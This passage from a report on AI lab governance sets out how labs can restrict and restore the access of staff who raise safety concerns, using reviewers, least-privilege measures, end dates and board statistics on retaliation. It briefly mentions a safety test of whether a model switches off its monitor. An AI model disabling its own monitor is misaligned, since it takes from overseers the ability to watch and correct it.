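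A board committee could appoint the reviewer, set his pay and have the sole power to dismiss him. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the company's directors, must approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports. It could approve the person who reviews access restrictions in the same way. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee could approve that person. Neither arrangement would help much if the complaint were about the directors. The company would then need an outside lawyer or retired judge with whom it had agreed terms before the complaint arrived.

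An outside reviewer would also have to read some of the company's most sensitive files, so more people could leak them. The reviewer should read them on a company machine with exports disabled, and seldom needs to see the weights or architecture.

#### A leak inquiry into the disclosers

The separation is weakest when the company suspects the disclosers of a leak. OpenAI's inquiry looked into suspected contact with an outside safety researcher, and the evidence included chats with him. Anyone who read those chats would have seen what the three thought about safety. Removing every mention of their concerns from the security file would have removed most of the evidence, including anything in their favour.

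The executives who order a leak inquiry may be the people the disclosers have criticised. They may sincerely want to stop the leak and also be pleased when the suspects turn out to be their critics. Excluding them from the final decision would not be enough, because they could already have influenced who was suspected.

The reviewer therefore has to be involved earlier than in an ordinary case. He should approve the list of suspects, and the reason for including each one, before anyone asks to see a phone. An outside investigator could then read the relevant conversations and give the security team only the passages that might contain secrets. The reviewer should check the passages the investigator left out, since they may show that the company had authorised the contact.

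Even an outside investigator will know that the suspects made safety disclosures, and the company can't prove that this didn't affect the investigator's judgement. It can only keep a record that others can check. The most useful part would be a dated list showing how the company selected the suspects before anyone read their messages.

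## Choosing, limiting and ending a restriction

Even with good evidence for restricting a discloser's access, a company can choose a measure that is too broad or lasts too long. If one suspicious download leads to a two-month lockout, the researcher loses two months of work, and the danger she reported may go unexamined for just as long. The company should decide which harm it fears, choose the mildest measure that would prevent it, and set an end date.

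Two public bodies have published guidance that an AI lab can adapt, although neither wrote it for whistleblower cases at AI labs. Acas, which advises British employers and staff on workplace disputes, covers suspension from work. NIST, the US standards agency, covers access to computer systems in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of security measures last updated in August 2025. One of its main principles is least privilege, which means giving people only the access they need for their assigned work.

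Acas tells employers not to suspend anyone automatically. They should gather some initial facts and consider suspension only if they reasonably believe it would protect the investigation, the business, other staff or the person under investigation. Even then, they should first look for an alternative, such as removing some of the person's duties or their access to one tool. Acas gives the example of removing an employee's access to the finance system while the employer investigates a large amount of missing money. Similarly, a lab that suspects a researcher of copying weights could block her from doing so and let her keep reading the incident log.

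British employers don't have to follow this guidance, but the law firm Menzies Law warns that ignoring it could lead to claims. Another firm, Mishcon de Reya (2022), observes that employers under time pressure tend to suspend people without much thought, and advises them to check first that the contract allows suspension. A US company can adopt the same approach voluntarily.

### Matching the measure to the risk

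| Measure | What it prevents | Cost to the discloser and the safety work | When it is excessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer logging | Nothing directly, but it helps the company detect and reconstruct misuse | Her work continues, but she may avoid contacts or records she needs | It captures her messages to a lawyer or regulator |
| Blocked bulk export | Copying weights or thousands of records at once | Experiments that move large files stop or slow down | Her job requires such transfers and someone could approve them individually |
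| A second person's approval | Acting alone, for example to open the weights or change a training run | Delays; a colleague learns what she is examining | It applies to routine reading, or the approver is someone she accused |
| Read-only access | Altering records, deleting evidence or planting flaws in code | She can study the evidence but can't run or correct anything | The company fears only copying, which read-only access may not stop |
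| Removal from one system | Misuse of that system through her account | She loses part of her job and perhaps the evidence for her complaint | Blocking exports or changes would be enough |
| Full lock with paid leave | Nearly all further misuse through her account, but not use of what she has already copied or remembers | Her work stops, she is isolated, and colleagues notice | Any narrower measure would prevent the harm |

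Some of these measures should apply to everyone with privileged access. NIST's general controls include logging the use of privileged functions, so a lab that follows them may already have the records it needs when an alert goes off. Extra logging of a discloser carries a risk that is easy to overlook. NIST warns that monitoring accounts for unusual use may reveal behaviour the organisation did not know about, which in her case might include speaking to a regulator. The company should therefore log what she does with the weights or the incident records, but not monitor her messages.

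Read-only access stops an employee from deleting entries in the incident log, but she may still be able to download all of them. An export block prevents the download but may leave her able to delete entries. If the company fears both, it can combine the two measures. The researcher could then still read the log and explain it to the board, which she couldn't do if the company removed her from the system.

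When an action needs a second person's approval, NIST suggests rotating the approvers to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation also prevents one hostile colleague from blocking a discloser's work for weeks. NIST adds that organisations should consider the danger of requiring two approvals when protecting the public requires an immediate response. A researcher who supervises tests of a dangerous model should still be able to stop a test alone, even if she needs a colleague's approval to start one.

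#### Whose access to restrict

Sometimes the company should restrict someone other than the discloser. Acas says that if an employer has to separate two people after one makes a serious complaint about the other, it usually should not move the one who complained unless, for example, she asks to move. Suppose a researcher reports that her manager has been rewriting entries in the incident log. The manager's permission to edit the log is a more obvious threat to the evidence than the researcher's permission to read it. The company could make the log read-only for both of them. This would protect the record without assuming that either is guilty, and if the researcher only reads the log, she would lose no access she uses.

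Full leave is sometimes necessary, such as when an employee has been pressing witnesses to change their accounts or removing hardware from the building. But Wedderburn, a workplace policy specialist at Acas, writes that suspension can be profoundly distressing and can also affect the suspended person's close colleagues. At a lab, these colleagues are often other safety researchers, who may be deciding whether to report something themselves.

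### What a restriction should leave intact

#### Pay and shares

A suspended employee should keep their pay and any benefits in their contract, according to Acas' *Pay and holiday*. Acas warns that an employer who cuts pay risks legal action even if the contract appears to allow it. The benefits it gives as examples, a bonus and gym membership, are worth little compared with the shares many AI researchers receive. A lab's policy should state that shares continue to vest during any restriction or leave, so that the employee keeps earning the right to them. Otherwise a manager could cost someone a large sum by extending an inquiry past a vesting date. The promise would cost the company little, since it had already agreed to give the employee the shares if they stayed.

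#### Ways to report and get advice

A discloser who loses privileged access still needs to reach the board, the lab's reporting channel, her lawyer and any regulator. This is easier if the lab gives staff separate accounts for ordinary and privileged work, so that it can suspend her privileged account and leave her email working. NIST recommends that people who can reach security functions use an ordinary account for everything else, and a lab could do the same for access to weights and training systems. If it has to lock both accounts, it should give her a telephone number and an outside address for reporting, and tell her who will receive what she sends.

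A lab should change the standard British suspension letter before sending it to a discloser. Acas' *Suspension during an investigation at work letter template* bars the employee from discussing the investigation with anyone she works with unless the employer agrees, and from using work equipment without permission. These are ordinary ways to protect an inquiry, but a researcher who has written to the board might conclude that she may no longer answer its questions, or that she needs permission to call a regulator. The lab should state plainly that nothing in the letter limits her contact with the board, the reporting channel, her lawyer or public authorities. It should also let her talk to colleagues about other matters, which Acas considers usually reasonable.

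#### The evidence and the safety work

The company should preserve the records she cited before it changes her access, or at the same time if the risk is urgent. NIST recommends that staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. Here, that means the person who locks her account can't alter the log showing what she did or what she was complaining about. The company should give her a list of the preserved records so that she can point out anything missing.

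Someone also has to take over her safety work. If she was testing whether a model switches off its monitor, the company should name a colleague with the skills and access to finish the test. The managers she accused should not choose this person. She should be able to brief her replacement, with a neutral colleague present if necessary, since she may be the only person who knows, for example, that two log entries describe the same event. If nobody else can do the work, the company should consider giving her supervised access or delaying the decision that depends on the test. Even if there is a good reason for her leave, it would be hard to defend releasing the model while its only tester is away.

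### Reasons, end dates and restoration

KJZZ reports that when OpenAI dismissed Balesni, he invited the company to write to him with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not. According to Engadget, Wang warned colleagues that they could be next "without being told why". Written reasons might not have persuaded either researcher, but they would have put the company's explanation on record when it made the decision and given the researchers something specific to answer.

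British law does not require an employer to put a suspension in writing, but Acas advises doing so. It also advises telling the person as much as possible about what the investigation covers, why they are involved and why the employer chose suspension. Its template letter lists the alternatives the employer considered and why the employer rejected them. This is probably the most useful part for a lab to copy, because a manager who has to explain why they rejected an export block may realize that one would be enough.

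A notice that mentions only "security concerns" gives the employee no specific claim to respond to. A better notice would give the date and time of the suspect transfer, the kind of files involved and why it caused concern. It would also list the permissions she has lost and kept, who approved the change, when it ends and how to challenge it. If the company has to leave out sensitive details, it should give the reviewer the full version. If the company has reached no conclusion about misconduct, it should tell the employee that too.

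#### Why the end date matters

Acas sets no maximum length for suspension, but it advises employers to keep any suspension as short as possible and review it regularly. A longer suspension is more likely to harm the person's health, become unreasonable and destroy trust. An employee who objects can complain informally and then file a grievance, but the employer still decides whether the suspension continues. If the employee has made a safety disclosure, the independent reviewer should decide instead.

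The company should give every restriction an end date and state what would allow it to end sooner. If the only open issue is where a file went, the restriction should end when investigators find out. To extend it, security should have to show what it has learned, what remains unknown and why a milder measure would not be enough now. Repeating the original suspicion isn't enough, because the company has already had two weeks to investigate it. The reviewer should also count the total time from the first day of the first restriction, so that nobody can stretch a two-week restriction to four months by renewing it every two weeks.

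An automatic end date carries some risk, since the reviewer might be ill on the day a genuine suspect regains access to the weights. The company can prevent this by naming a deputy and reminding both people several days before the end date. Indefinite restrictions would be a poor solution, because an employee would stay locked out whenever somebody forgot about her.

#### Giving access back

Restoring a discloser's access takes more than reversing one setting, because her team may have moved the project to a new system or colleagues may have taken her off a mailing list. The company should record her permissions before the restriction and, when the restriction ends, compare them with those of colleagues in the same job. It should also end any extra logging and tell everyone it informed of the restriction that she has been cleared. It should not count the lost weeks against her in her next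 performance review.

A month after the company restores an employee's access, the reviewer should ask her whether she is doing her previous work again, because a manager can restore every permission but stop inviting her to the meetings where people use them. If her access has since changed for an ordinary reason, such as the end of a project, the company should show her that it treated the rest of the team the same way.

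### Removing unneeded access before a dispute

A company that regularly removes old permissions has fewer difficult decisions to make after a disclosure. NIST recommends reviewing privileges periodically, at a frequency each organisation chooses, and removing those people no longer need. Wang's access to an executive's email is the kind of permission such a review should catch.

Removing a permission on a set schedule is much easier to defend than removing it after its holder makes a disclosure. If the company first notices an unneeded permission after a disclosure, it can still remove the permission, but it should do so for everyone who has it and have the reviewer check the list of names.

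A careless review of permissions could damage safety work. For example, a rule that removes every permission unused for 90 days could lock an incident investigator out of a log she rarely opens but may need within minutes. Her team should be able to keep such access by explaining what it is for. Where the need is real but rare, the company could require a second person's approval instead.

Staff should also be able to see changes to their own access. An optional NIST control notifies people at logon of changes to their accounts' security settings. A researcher who lost a permission would then find out that day and could ask about it while the person who removed it still remembered why.

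### An illustration: one alert, two outcomes

The following case is invented, and no law sets its deadlines. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities writes to the board. Nine days later, on a Monday evening, software flags her account because it is sending 300 gigabytes from the model weight store to an unrecognised address.

| Time | Innocent explanation | Confirmed copying |
|---|---|---|
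| Hour 0 | The software raises an alert and an analyst opens the record | The same |
| Hour 1 | The analyst stops the transfer, blocks exports from her account, tells her and sends the file to the reviewer | The same |
| Hour 6 | She has identified the address as a new company test machine; the analyst asks IT to confirm | The company has traced the address to her private storage account, which she admits holds a full copy of another model's weights; security locks her work accounts |
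| By hour 72 | The reviewer has confirmed her explanation and lifted the block at hour 20 | The reviewer has heard her account and approved the lock, with paid leave |
| By day 14 | All her access is back, and IT has corrected the list of approved machines | The company ends her access to weights permanently and starts disciplinary proceedings |

One hour is demanding but realistic. According to Cloudaware's *AC-2(13) Disable Accounts for High-risk Individuals (M)(H)*, FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, allows one hour to disable an account after a significant risk is discovered. NIST's control applies when there is "reliable evidence" that a person intends harm or that an adversary will act through them. The analyst doesn't have such evidence at hour 1, so he blocks exports and leaves the rest of her account working. He also has to stop the running transfer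 because, according to NIST, some systems apply a withdrawn permission only when the user next tries to open the file, and the transfer might finish before then.

#### With an innocent explanation

The researcher was moving a checkpoint that she had permission to test. The company had installed the test machine a week earlier, and nobody had added its address to the approved list. She explains this on Monday night, and IT confirms it in the morning.

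The reviewer reads both the security file and her letter to the board. He checks whether the analyst would have blocked the same transfer from another account, and finds that the analyst had done so twice that year. He lifts the block at hour 20. The 72 hours are a limit, and keeping the block until Thursday would punish her for the company's slow procedure. She loses access for most of a working day but can still read the incident log.

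The company tells her in writing that it found no breach and has restored all her permissions. It also corrects the list of machines, because without the correction her next test would set off another alert, and her colleagues would see security stop her work again a few weeks after she complained.

#### With confirmed copying of weights

In this case the alert and the first measure are the same, but the address leads to a private storage account. An earlier transfer had put a complete copy of a model's weights there. When the company calls the researcher, she says the account is hers and that she wanted proof that the model switches off its monitor. Her admission makes a stolen login unlikely.

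The company now has a strong reason to lock her work accounts and take back her devices. Her motive may have been honest, but a hacker who got into the storage account could still take the weights. Locking her work accounts prevents further copying but doesn't secure the copy she already has, so the company asks her to preserve the access records and hand over control of the storage account, and asks the provider to freeze it. Its lawyers decide whether to call the police. Under Acas's guidance, a police inquiry would not by itself require suspension, but the unsecured copy justifies suspending her for now.

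By hour 72 the reviewer has heard from her and read her letter to the board. He approves the lock because the company would have locked out anyone who had copied the weights. He also makes sure that a colleague outside her managers' control continues her tests, because her managers may be hiding a dangerous fault in the model even though she was wrong to take the weights home.

By day 14 investigators have secured the copy and found no sign that anyone else opened it. The company permanently ends her access to weights and starts disciplinary proceedings. It keeps paying her until they end, and she can still speak to her lawyer and regulators. If the company dismisses her, it also needs to plan her departure. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has added material on involuntary departures to its guide for employers.

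#### When the answer is still unclear

Some inquiries take longer than fourteen days. Suppose the researcher denies that the storage account is hers, and the provider has not yet released its records but has promised an answer within a week. The reviewer could then extend the block on copying weights by ten days, so that there is time for the answer to arrive, and restore her access to everything else under a new login. He would give her his reasons in writing. The deadline requires the company to decide which restrictions it still needs, even if it doesn't yet know what happened.

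### How a board can check the pattern

Each restriction may look reasonable on its own even if disclosers lose access far more often than their colleagues. A board can check for this by comparing the restriction rates of the two groups. Suppose a lab has 2,000 people with privileged access, and 40 of them made safety disclosures last year. It restricted 6 of the 40 disclosers, or 15%, and 59 of the other 1,960, or 3%.

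If the disclosers had lost access at the same rate as everyone else, about 1.2 of them would have done so. To find out how unusual six is, the board can imagine the lab choosing all 65 restricted people by lottery from the 2,000. The probability that exactly *k* of them are disclosers is:

**P(k) = C(40, k) × C(1,960, 65 − k) / C(2,000, 65)**

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. Adding the results for six or more gives about 0.15%, or roughly one lottery in 670. The next table shows how quickly the probability falls as the number of disclosers rises, with the total fixed at 65 restrictions.

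| Disclosers restricted | Probability of at least that many in a lottery |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.8% |
| 6 | 0.15% |

A board that saw three restricted disclosers would have little statistical reason for concern, but six should lead it to open an inquiry. The board still wouldn't know that anyone had retaliated. A lottery would have a 0.15% chance of producing such a result, which does not mean that the company is 99.85% likely to be guilty. No lab restricts access by lottery, so something other than retaliation may explain the difference.

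The disclosers' jobs are the most likely innocent reason for the gap. Suppose all 40 disclosers and 160 other staff work with weights and incident logs every day. The lab restricted 24 of those 160, which is also 15%, and only 35 of the remaining 1,800. The disclosers were then restricted at the same rate as people who do similar work, and the gap comes from including hundreds of employees who rarely touch anything sensitive. But if the lab had restricted only 5 of the 160, or about 3%, the disclosers' jobs would not explain the gap, and the board should be much more worried.

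The board should also count only restrictions that came after a disclosure. If an employee loses access in March and complains about it in April, the complaint did not cause the restriction, so her case doesn't belong among the six. The board should compare similar periods, because people who made disclosures in November have had only a few weeks in which to be restricted, while their colleagues have had the whole year. For example, it could compare the six months after each disclosure with the same six months for colleagues in similar jobs.

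If a board makes 20 independent comparisons, by team, by type of measure and so on, luck alone gives it a 64% chance of finding at least one result that would occur less than 5% of the time in a single comparison. The board should therefore choose its main comparison in advance. A result with a 0.15% chance of occurring by luck in one comparison would still be notable after 20, because the chance of finding at least one that extreme would be only about 3%.

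The inquiry should then examine all six files and a sample of files on similar colleagues to find out who first looked at each person and why, whether the same alert led to the same measure for others, and how long each restriction lasted. Duration matters because a lab could restrict disclosers and colleagues equally often but restore the colleagues' access after two days and the disclosers' after two months. The reviewer can give the board the counts without names. If the reviewer approved the restrictions, someone from outside the company can read the files instead.

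A normal overall rate doesn't show that every restriction was justified. If the lab had restricted only one of the 40 disclosers, the rate would be 2.5%, slightly below that of other staff, but a manager might still have ordered that restriction out of anger. At a small company, the count is almost useless. With five disclosers and a normal rate of 3%, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will lose access by coincidence. The board of such a company should have someone independent read every file instead of relying on statistics.
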